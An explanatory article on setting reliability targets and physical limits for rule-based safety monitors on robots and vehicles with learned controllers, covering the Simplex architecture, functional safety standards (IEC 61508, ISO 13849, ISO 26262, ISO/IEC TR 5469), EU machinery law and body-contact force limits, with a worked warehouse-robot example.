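# Setting reliability targets for rule-based safety limits on machines steered by learned controllers

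## What a safety envelope is and how its reliability is expressed

A safety envelope is a set of stated limits on speed, force, position or separation that a machine must stay within, whatever its main controller commands. Engineers have set such limits for industrial plant and aircraft for decades, and now also set them for robots and vehicles with learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules written by a person. Nobody can yet show that a learned controller is safe enough by itself. The safety case (the documented argument that the machine is fit to use) therefore depends on the limits and on how rarely the equipment that enforces them fails.

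### One demand, from sensor to brake

Consider a warehouse robot that carries shelving along aisles where people also walk. A neural network takes in camera images and sends speed and steering commands to the motors. A separate speed limiter, with nothing learned in it, measures the wheel speed with a sensor, compares the reading with a fixed limit in a small logic unit, and works a brake. Let the limit be 1.5 metres per second. (All figures for this robot are illustrative.)

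Suppose the network misclassifies a shiny floor as an open aisle and commands a speed of 2.5 metres per second. The robot accelerates, and when its measured speed reaches 1.5 metres per second, the logic unit cuts the current that holds the brake open. A spring then closes the brake and the robot stops. The logic unit doesn't need information about the cause, so it would respond the same way if a programming error or a corrupted message had made the robot speed up.

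A demand is an occasion when the learned controller would break the envelope if nothing else acted, and the demand rate is the number of demands per hour of operation. The sensor, logic and brake form the monitor, the non-learned equipment that checks and enforces the envelope. Braking is the fallback, the simple action the monitor takes when the machine is about to break a limit.

Suppose the sensor had stuck at 1 metre per second a month earlier. The robot would have kept working, and nobody would have noticed the fault until the demand came and the brake stayed open. A fault that leaves the monitor unable to act on a demand is a dangerous failure.

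The limiter must also act early enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the states that currently break no limit from the smaller safe set, the states from which the fallback can always keep the machine within its limits. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit it yet, but braking cannot prevent the crash. If a machine can slow down at a rate *a* and is a distance *d* from an obstacle, its stopping distance from speed *v*, which is *v*²/2*a*, must not exceed *d*, so its highest safe speed is √(2*ad*). A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared may approach a shelf at 2 metres per second from one metre away, but only at 1 metre per second from a quarter of a metre. These speeds make no allowance for delay in the sensor and brake.

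### Why the burden falls on the simple part

An engineer can check an ordinary component against its written specification. For a learned component, the specification is a set of training examples, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example for every combination of inputs. Mathematical methods can certify a network against some narrow kinds of disturbance, but they do not scale to large networks, so engineers rely on testing instead.

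The events that matter are rare, which makes them hard to test for. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that reaching an acceptance level common in automated driving takes hundreds of millions of test miles. Conditions also drift away from the training data after the machine enters service. The National Academies conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical basis gives little weight to rare events.

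The speed limiter avoids most of these problems. Its designers only have to define excessive speed, not good driving, and the logic is small enough to analyse completely. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the analysis gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. The warehouse can therefore retrain its network every week and keep the same limiter.

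Retraining can still change the number of demands. The British safety regulator HSE warns that failures of an ordinary control system can increase the demand rate on the safety system and so raise the overall probability of failure. Hobbs and colleagues likewise do not present the monitor as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

The reason for trusting the simple part is easiest to see in a software example. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes two programs that sort a list, a slow one that has been proved correct and a fast one that has not. The fast program runs first, inside a verified wrapper that lets it reorder items but not add, delete or alter any. The wrapper then checks that the list is in order, which is far easier than sorting it. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts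 the list. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and the proof would still hold if a human replaced the fast program.

A robot's monitor cannot check so much. There is often no way to tell whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's answer is to ask only whether the state that would follow lies within the region where the simple controller can still recover, and to let the command through if it does. For this to work, three things must hold:

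- faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part (the network must have no means of rewriting the 1.5 in the logic unit);
- the simple part always runs in time;
- the simple part functions correctly despite every fault in a stated fault model.

The last condition contains a fault assumption, a statement of which failures of a component the rest of the system must withstand. For a speed limiter, designers can assume that the network might command any speed. It is less clear what to assume when a network also supplies information that the monitor uses, such as whether a person is near.

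### The Simplex architecture and its descendants

The arrangement comes from the Simplex architecture, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s to replace software in factories and defence systems without stopping them. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, began with a problem in systems where identical computers decide by majority vote. Upgrading a minority of the computers has no effect, and upgrading the majority brings down the system if the upgrade contains a bug. Simplex instead allowed the redundant parts to differ, as long as each met the same safety requirements. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied it to a semiconductor manufacturing process. By 2001 Sha was presenting it as a general idea,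 "using simplicity to control complexity", with a switch between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. Later writers kept the structure under other names. Aerospace engineers call it runtime assurance, control theorists call it a safety filter, and people who work on autonomous vehicles often call it a doer and a checker.

Sha uses the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is complex and new to that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in use for over 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the region that the secondary controller can stabilise.

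Variants of Simplex mostly correct an assumption in the original. *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture for Real-Time Embedded System Safety* (Bak, 2009) adapted it to embedded systems, where formally verifying all the control software is often impractical. Sha also proposed putting the simple controller on its own programmable chip, so that faults in the operating system could not affect it. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha) dealt with physical damage. A backup controller that suits a healthy machine may not suit one whose motion has changed, such as a robot with a flat tyre or an unbalanced load. Other designs put a monitor at each layer of control, or give one monitor several fallbacks to choose from.

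### Clipping, switching and cutting power

A monitor can intervene in three ways, and they differ in what else has to work.

Clipping replaces a command with the nearest permitted one. If the limit is 1.5 metres per second and the network commands 2.5, the motors receive 1.5 and the robot keeps working. More elaborate versions calculate at every instant which commands keep the machine in the safe set and pick the one closest to the original. This gives smooth motion but, as Hobbs and colleagues note, takes more computation. Clipping also relies on the motors to follow the clipped command, so it may have no effect if the fault is in the motor drive.

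In switching, the safety envelope transfers control of the machine to a separate backup controller. For example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter rolls the wings level and pulls up when the predicted recovery path would meet the terrain. The designer must also decide when the backup returns control. A switch that releases as soon as the danger clears can alternate rapidly between controllers, which wears out actuators. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until the machine meets a separate release condition or a person resets it.

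Cutting power removes the energy. Sha and colleagues give the everyday example of a circuit breaker, which trips when the current is too large. Little has to work for this to succeed, but it is a fallback only for a machine that is safe without power. A warehouse robot with a spring-closed brake on a level floor meets that condition, but an aeroplane does not, and its equivalent of stopping is to circle in clear air.

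### Missed demands and false trips

Coverage is the share of demands that the monitor detects and handles successfully. Safety standards also use "diagnostic coverage" for a different quantity, the share of a device's own dangerous failures that its self-tests find. The monitor can miss a demand because it has already failed, or because it cannot recognise that kind of demand even when working. For example, a wheel sensor on a skidding robot detects that the wheels have stopped, but not that the robot is still moving.

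A false trip, an intervention when none was needed, can lead to the protection being removed altogether. During the development of Auto GCAS, according to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. They had pilots fly at the ground and start the recovery when they were no longer comfortable. Based on these runs, they classed a pull-up as a nuisance if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Lift doors call for the opposite balance, since failing to detect a person causes harm and reopening unnecessarily does not.

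### Random failures and systematic faults

Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out, as when a relay welds shut or a sensor cracks. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate from large numbers of similar parts. These are the failures that the reliability calculations in IEC 61508 quantify. IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly).

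A systematic fault is a flaw in specification or design that causes failure every time the triggering conditions occur. Suppose an engineer enters the wrong wheel diameter, so the logic unit reads the speed 20% low. The brake then acts at almost 1.9 metres per second instead of 1.5 on every robot in the fleet, even though no part has broken. A second logic unit with the same wrong diameter would not help. Sha and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that, for computers in general, replication does not protect against design errors. A common-cause failure occurs when one event or flaw disables two parts that the designers assumed would fail separately. HSE's remedies include using different technologies, separating power supplies, keeping parts physically apart, and preferring simple solutions to complex ones.

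### Two measures, and why there are two

IEC 61508 expresses the reliability of a safety function as the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) if the function is rarely needed, or as the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) if it is used frequently or continuously.

An example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose a monitor fails dangerously once in a million hours, and technicians test it every 2,000 hours and repair any failure they find. Each failure then goes undetected for 1,000 hours on average, so the monitor is out of action about a thousandth of the time and its PFD is 0.001. If a demand occurs once every 20,000 hours, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD gives one accident in 20 million hours.

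The same multiplication gives the wrong accident rate when demands are frequent. At two demands an hour, it predicts an accident every 500 hours from equipment that fails once in a million hours. A failure does not stay hidden until the next test, because a demand arrives within the hour and the accident reveals it. The chip maker Analog Devices states the rule that the rate of hazardous events cannot exceed the rate of undetected dangerous failures. When demands are this frequent, the PFH is the accident rate if every unhandled demand does harm.

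IEC puts the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. Low demand also requires that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests, the periodic checks that reveal hidden failures. If technicians test a device only every four years, it counts as low demand only up to one demand every two years. The one-year threshold has a numerical basis, since the two measures give the same accident rate at one demand per 10,000 hours, and a year has 8,760 hours. The consultancy Kenexis nevertheless calls the threshold technically wrong and would classify by test frequency alone. The example above supports that view, because the multiplication becomes inaccurate when demands arrive faster than tests.

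Each measure has four bands, the safety integrity levels (SIL), which state how reliable a safety function has to be.

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high or continuous demand) | Upper limit of the PFH band, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 years |

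The years are years of non-stop operation. Nobody may claim a PFH below 10⁻⁹, the floor of SIL 4.

The warehouse robot belongs in the PFH column. The main body of the machinery standard IEC 62061 covers high or continuous demand, and a network that oversteps its limit twice an hour makes some 17,000 demands a year. The PFH calculation at that pace leaves out the demand rate, but the network's behaviour still affects safety through systematic faults. Suppose the limiter's hardware achieves a PFH of 10⁻⁷, but one demand in a million is of a kind that the intact limiter cannot recognise. Two demands an hour then produce two accidents per million hours, twenty times the hardware figure. Tables of component failure rates do not include that one-in-a-million fraction, which depends on what the network does.

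Direct observation is also slow. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a single robot would have to run for over 1,100 years to show one failure on average. A fleet of a thousand would need more than a year, with the design and the network unchanged throughout. So for any such machine, we have to settle both how rarely its envelope must fail and how anyone could know that it fails that rarely.

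## What standards and law require

Engineers who follow a safety standard first assess how people could be harmed if the safety envelope fails, then use that assessment to set the monitor's maximum permitted failure rate.

Hess and colleagues put the logic that the standards share into one equation. The acceptable rate of severe harm, *A*, is a product of four factors:

*A* = *R* × *P*(critical event) × *P*(nobody controls it) × *P*(severe harm)

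*R* is the number of times per hour that the machine behaves hazardously, and each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. A designer sets *A*, estimates the three probabilities and solves for *R*.

For the warehouse robot, hazardous behaviour means travelling faster than 1.5 metres per second because the limiter has failed. Suppose the operator accepts one severe injury in 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). A person is in the robot's path 10% of the time, cannot get out of the way in half of those cases, and is severely injured in one collision out of five. These probabilities multiply to 0.01, so *R* can be at most 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 2 band. If the aisle becomes so busy that somebody is always in the path, *R* must fall to 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the same robot needs a SIL 3 limiter.

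### From harm to a target

Designers rarely have good figures for these probabilities, so most standards use coarse categories. Under ISO 13849, a standard for machinery control systems, the designer decides whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people enter the danger zone seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. These answers determine the required performance level (PL), from a to e.

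If injuries could be serious and people are often exposed, the robot's limiter needs PL d when people can usually step aside and PL e when they cannot. PL d permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and PL e less than one per ten million. Judging whether a warehouse worker can avoid the robot therefore changes the target by a factor of ten.

IEC 61508 leaves the choice of method open. One of its example methods, the risk graph, adds a fourth factor, how often the hazardous event would happen without the safety system. For a machine with a learned controller, that frequency depends on the demand rate, so a network that triggers the safety system less often could justify a lower target. ISO 13849 permits a similar but smaller reduction, of one level, where the hazardous event is unlikely.

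ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, gives no such credit. Its automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) run from A to D. Engineers rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3. Exposure is the share of operating time the car spends in the relevant driving situation, not how often the system malfunctions, and its top class starts at about 10%. Controllability gets the worst rating, 3, if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm. The standard uses a table to combine the ratings, but adding them gives the same result: a total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. Unintended full steering at motorway speed scores 3, 4 and 3, so it is ASIL D. A car without an attentive driver loses most of its controllability, so automation tends to raise the ratings.

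In civil aviation, the maximum allowed probability of a failure condition depends on its severity alone. A condition that would prevent a large aeroplane from continuing to fly and land safely is "catastrophic". Its average probability must be no more than about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, and no single failure may cause it. The limits for "hazardous" and "major" conditions are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

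| Scheme | What sets the target | Levels | Strictest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (general) | Severity, exposure, avoidability and frequency of the event, in the risk graph | SIL 1 to 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| ISO 13849 (machinery) | Severity, exposure, avoidability | PL a to e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Severity, exposure, controllability | ASIL A to D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
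| Large aeroplanes | Severity | Classes of failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |

The machinery levels correspond fairly directly to SILs. PL e covers the same band as SIL 3, PL d the same band as SIL 2, and PL b and c together cover SIL 1. PL a is weaker than any SIL, and ISO 13849 has no counterpart to SIL 4. The car and aviation figures are harder to match to SILs. The car figure covers random hardware failures that violate one safety goal, such as "do not steer without a command", and the aviation figure applies to one failure condition.

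### Where the figures come from

European certification guidance traces the aviation figure to past accident rates. According to the guidance, aeroplanes once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The guidance describes the figure of a hundred as arbitrary. For the smallest piston-engined aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration has accepted 10⁻⁶.

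The target was therefore set by agreement, starting from a measurement. As with the robot's limiter, confirming the figure by direct observation would take far too long, so manufacturers calculate the probability from component failure rates.

These calculations cover random failures. To reduce systematic faults, higher levels set stricter rules for specification, review and testing, on the assumption that more careful work leaves fewer faults. A SIL 3 label on a limiter is therefore based on both a calculated hardware failure rate and a record of how its makers worked. The label is good evidence that the design follows a practice that engineers, manufacturers and regulators have agreed on, but it does not show that the limiter has failed less than once in ten million hours.

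### How a simple part can carry the rating

All four schemes allow a complex part to have a low rating or none, provided that a simpler, sufficiently independent part has a high rating.

Under IEC 61508, a machine's ordinary control system needs no SIL if it is separate from and independent of the safety system. Engineers then cannot assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (10⁻⁵ per hour) unless they develop it as a safety system too. This restriction hardly matters for the warehouse network, which oversteps its limit twice an hour. Engineers must also identify the control system's reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and take them into account. This requirement is harder to meet because a network has no written rules for them to work through.

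ISO 13849 assigns performance levels only to the safety-related parts of a control system. If those parts use two channels, the design must score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of measures against common-cause failure. Physical separation earns 15 points and diverse technology earns 20. A design can therefore pass with the same technology in both channels, which would leave both channels open to the same design error.

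ISO 26262 has a formal procedure called ASIL decomposition. Engineers split one safety requirement between two independent elements and may then give each a lower rating. An ASIL D requirement can become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM. The last option suits a learned controller, because the limiter takes the full ASIL D and the network needs only ordinary quality management. Engineers write the network's rating as QM(D), so that the original level stays visible. The standard attaches several conditions:

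- each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself;
- a fault in one element must not spread to the other, and no common cause may defeat both (engineers must show this with an analysis of dependent failures);
- the target for random hardware failures still applies to the whole, at the original level;
- engineers integrate and test the combined system at the original level.

Two copies of the same software do not normally count as independent, and sharing a sensor can also make two parts dependent. A speed limiter with its own wheel sensor can reasonably be called independent of a network that steers by camera. A limiter that slows the car only when the network detects a pedestrian cannot, because both parts fail if the network misses one.

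In aviation, the closest equivalent is ASTM F3269, a standard practice for bounding the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. ASTM International first published it in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It covers the runtime assurance arrangement that began with the Simplex architecture. The complex function may be a learned controller that nobody can certify by the usual route. The arrangement surrounds it with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. These surrounding parts must meet the level of assurance appropriate to the hazard, and the complex function must be unable to interfere with them. The input manager is needed because even a perfect monitor could let the aircraft fly into a hill if its position data were corrupted.

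F3269 allows a wider gap in development rigor between the learned controller and its safety limits than ARP4754, the general guideline for aircraft development. ARP4754 grades development work from A (strictest) to E. If two independent functions would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, a developer may hold one to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. The guideline allows neither to fall below C, so a learned controller that cannot meet C would need an aviation authority to accept the runtime assurance argument for that aircraft.

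### The usage levels of ISO/IEC TR 5469

The committees that set the levels in these schemes did not have learned controllers in mind. ISO and the IEC addressed the gap in January 2024 with a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and India adopted the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It also covers the arrangement considered here, in which a non-AI safety function keeps AI-controlled equipment safe.

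The document classifies AI applications along two axes. The first is the usage level, which depends on how close the AI is to the safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make automated decisions | A network detects people and applies the brake |
| A2 | Works in the safety system but makes no automated decisions | A network diagnoses brake wear |
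| B1 | Helps only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A network helps to write the limiter's code |
| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A network helps to develop a brake-wear display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The steering network changes how often the limiter must act |
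| D | Is outside the safety function and has no impact on it, thanks to segregation and behaviour control | A network on a separate computer plans where to store goods |

The second axis is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify further methods that cover what the standards miss. For Class III, no known set of methods does this. One product can contain several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

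### Which level a bounded controller falls under

TR 5469 gives a changed demand rate as an example of level C. On a plain reading, most bounded learned controllers therefore fall under level C. The warehouse network, for example, is outside the safety function but determines how often the limiter has to act.

Level D arguably applies. If the designers choose a PFH target that assumes continuous demand, the required failure rate stays the same however often the network's commands exceed the envelope. The limiter runs on its own hardware, so the network cannot corrupt it, and the envelope might count as the behaviour control that level D requires.

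That argument works only if the demands do not affect the limiter. Frequent braking wears the brake, and a retrained network may produce kinds of demand that the limiter cannot detect, such as a skid that the wheel sensor misses. The envelope restricts the robot's speed, but not how often or in what way the network brings it to the limit. It seems safer to treat level C as the default and require the developer to prove level D. A developer could strengthen the case by locking the robot after, say, three interventions in an hour until a person has inspected it, which would cap the demand rate whatever the network had learned.

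At level D, existing risk-reduction methods are enough for every technology class, and the AI may keep learning in service. At level C, the AI may learn only offline, during development. The warehouse could presumably still retrain its network every week if it treated each version as a new development release, but the robot could not adjust its own network between shifts. A Class II network at level C must also meet additional requirements, and for a Class III network the document recognises no adequate method. A developer with a large, opaque network therefore has a strong reason to claim level D.

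If the network also supplies information to the monitor, neither level fits. For example, a robot might have fixed speed limits of 0.3 metres per second near people and 1.5 elsewhere, with a network deciding whether anyone is near. Although the limits are simple, the network makes a decision within the safety function, so this use is level A1.

The classification is not binding. TR 5469 presents it as an example, and a technical report contains guidance, not requirements. An assessor could reasonably disagree with a developer about the level, and the report provides no test to settle the dispute.

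### Supervision with constraints

Clause 10 of TR 5469 favors an architecture that tolerates failures over one that relies only on improving the AI. It lists three main options: a non-AI backup, a supervisor that restricts the AI to a safe subset of actions, and several learned components whose outputs are combined by voting. Any one can be sufficient. The supervisor may use AI, but the developer must then consider how independent it is of the component it monitors.

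Clause 10.2.3 covers the supervisor, which it also calls a safety cage. According to the clause, if the limits are too simple, the learned component ends up imitating the limiter, and there is no longer any benefit to using a learned component. A warehouse robot limited to 0.3 metres per second everywhere would move slowly along every aisle, however good its network was.

Limiting the command alone is also unsuitable for many moving machines, because they do not respond at once. The limits should therefore depend on the machine's state, as the safe set does. The clause recommends methods from control theory, especially barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a machine inside a chosen set of states. Their guarantee covers only a limited range of worst-case inputs. The resulting sets also tend to be cautious and do not steer the machine back towards safer states. TR 5469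 therefore suggests using the barrier as a trigger for switching to a conventional stabilising controller.

The clause sets no failure rate for the supervisor, so engineers have to derive one from the safety assessment of the whole system. Clause 9.5 takes the same approach to core functions that nobody can prove correct. Engineers derive an acceptable failure rate from the goal for the system, then use that rate and the desired confidence to determine how much test data they need. A stopping function may need only repeated trials on site, while a network that detects people needs a large test database. The result is still a statistical estimate, not a hard upper bound, and it holds only while the test data resemble the conditions of use.

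Hess and colleagues point out that TR 5469 does not analyse how particular safety filters relate to functional safety. In their analysis, a filter acts on the controllability factor in the equation for severe harm. A filter with perfect knowledge of the machine, its surroundings and possible disturbances would bring the probability of an uncontrollable event to zero. Because real sensors and models are imperfect, they conclude that a filter can only reduce that probability.

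### Standards in preparation

The technical report's successor is a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but developers do not yet have a finished set of requirements to work to. Part 1 will contain the requirements, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. Its scope again includes non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, and engineers are to use it with the existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes it as the work of a joint group from the committees for AI and for functional safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will give examples of application. Its latest recorded step is the close of the committee ballot on 11 April 2026, so it is still a draft.

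For cars, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems. It also extends ISO 21448, which covers components that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. According to its introduction, detailed requirements are not possible because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Each project has to build its own safety argument instead.

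ISO/PAS 8800 applies where engineers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to the AI. It matches this condition to usage levels A1, A2 and C. A network that carries only QM(D) after decomposition is a borderline case. In February 2026, ISO (2026) listed proposals for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts, the other on general requirements.

China is also leading work on an international standard for AI safety in vehicles. The Chinese state news article *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) quotes Li Bo of China's automotive standards research institute on the standard's aims. For automated driving, Li gives a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers must divide among the AI subsystems in different scenarios.

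This rate, 10⁻⁴ per hour, is 10,000 times the ASIL D hardware figure, but Li's remark does not define "incident", so the two figures may count different events. If every incident were a demand on a separate monitor, a monitor with a PFD of 10⁻⁴ would reduce the rate of unhandled incidents to 10⁻⁸ per hour. If an incident meant harm to someone, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would be far too high.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

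European Union law sets no failure rates for machines. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, states what a machine must achieve and leaves most of the detail to standards. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, lists the correction that changed the date from 14 January.

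Several provisions come close to requiring a safety envelope. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. An outside body must also assess self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. A learned controller outside the safety function does not trigger this assessment, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned parts out of the monitor.

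A machine with AI in its safety functions could also fall under the EU's AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed this. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The regulation moved machinery to a separate part of the AI Act's annex, and its recital 42 gives overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as the reason, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The AI Act's high-risk requirements therefore no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machines.

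Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change. It argues that manufacturers will have no equivalent duties on matters such as data governance and quality management until the European Commission writes AI-specific safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until August 2028 to do so. The article gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and never applies the emergency brake. The objection is strongest for machines like this, where the AI itself performs the safety function. The Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving behaviour still apply, but they limit what the machine does and do not cover the quality of its training data.

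The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says manufacturers may rely on standards developed for the AI Act during the transition. Until harmonised standards appear, they must base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and they should consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. For the maker of a warehouse robot, that means choosing a performance level or SIL for the limiter under the existing machinery standards and documenting why the network cannot undermine it.

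## How speed, force and position limits are set

A performance level specifies how rarely the speed limiter may fail, but not whether 1.5 metres per second is the right limit. Even a perfectly reliable limiter does not protect people if it acts too late or at too high a speed. To set the limit, designers need measurements of what a human body can withstand and how quickly the machine can stop.

### How hard a robot may press

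Some industrial robots work beside people without a fence, so designers must assume a robot will sometimes touch someone. The limits on that contact come partly from an experiment that the University of Mainz completed in 2014 for DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 at 29 sites on the body. Of these people, 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers.

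In the tests described in DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, researchers held each subject still and pressed a plunger, 14 millimetres square with rounded edges, against the skin. They increased the force by 2 to 5 newtons per second (10 newtons is about the weight of a litre of water) until the subject pushed a button to signal pain.

The median pain threshold was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle and 58 newtons at the pad of the index finger. At the finger pad, a tenth of subjects felt pain by 35 newtons, and another tenth felt none until 102 newtons. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force, while age made little difference. The plunger left 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, so pain evidently begins well before serious injury. The results do not readily apply to people who are ill.

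In 2016 these measurements went into ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) prints the same limits, including these:

| Part of the body | Pressure when trapped (N/cm²) | Force when trapped (N) | Force in a brief, free impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (chewing muscle) | 110 | 65 | No higher value |
| Chest (breastbone) | 120 | 140 | 280 |
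| Back and shoulders (shoulder joint) | 160 | 210 | 420 |
| Hand (back of the non-dominant hand) | 190 | 140 | 280 |
| Lower leg (shin) | 220 | 130 | 260 |

A robot has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. A push of 100 newtons on a trapped hand is within the force limit, but if it acts through a metal edge of half a square centimetre, the pressure is 200 newtons per square centimetre, which is above the pressure limit.

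The pressure limits are the third quartile of the Mainz results, so about three quarters of the subjects had already felt pain at the limit. A DGUV institute derived the force limits from 180 publications, aiming to stay below even minor injury. The doubling for brief impacts also comes from the literature. The force limits alone give little protection when the contact area is small. The face limit of 65 newtons, for example, is more than twice the force at which 90% of the Mainz subjects felt pain under the plunger. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that ran follow-up studies, notes that most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 were provisional when ISO published it.

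The specification has since become part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for building industrial robots into a workplace. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the texts. The body limits kept their values. They sit in an annex that is formally only informative, although the main text refers to it, so a company could in principle justify a different limit for the hand, for example. Measuring contact forces and pressures, however, is now compulsory.

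### From a force limit to a speed limit

A monitor can check speed before a collision, but it can only detect force once the collision has begun. Designers therefore convert the force limit into a speed. The model in ISO/TS 15066 treats the body part as a spring. All the energy of the impact, ½*μv*², goes into compressing the spring, which stores *F*²/2*k* at a peak force *F*. Setting the two equal gives the highest permitted speed:

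*v* = *F* / √(*μk*)

Here *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* is the effective mass of the collision, given by 1/*μ* = 1/*m*(robot) + 1/*m*(body part). The specification defines *m*(robot) as the whole load plus half the mass of the moving parts.

An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram load has a mass of 10 kilograms in the model. If it strikes a free hand, for which the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the effective mass is 0.57 kilograms, and the force limit of 280 newtons allows a speed of 1.36 metres per second. If the hand is against a table and cannot move away, the effective mass rises to the arm's 10 kilograms and the permitted speed falls to 0.32 metres per second. A back has a higher force limit than a hand, but it has a mass of 40 kilograms in the model and recoils less easily than a free hand,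 so the permitted speed is 0.79 metres per second.

If the warehouse robot weighs 300 kilograms with its shelving, this method limits it to 6 centimetres per second to keep the force under 260 newtons if it pins someone's shin against a rack. That speed is impractical, so a heavy vehicle has to avoid contact instead.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested the model on four commercial arms. They found that the specification's definitions conflict when a robot traps a hand but backs away at once, as many robots now do. One of the arms may move at 1.25 metres per second if the engineer treats this as a brief, free impact, but at only 0.28 metres per second if the engineer counts the hand as immovable. The team expected the faster setting to produce over 500 newtons and did not try it. At the slower speeds, the model predicted 280 newtons for the hand, and they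 measured between 228 and 427. For the back, it predicted 420 newtons, and they measured between 147 and 311.

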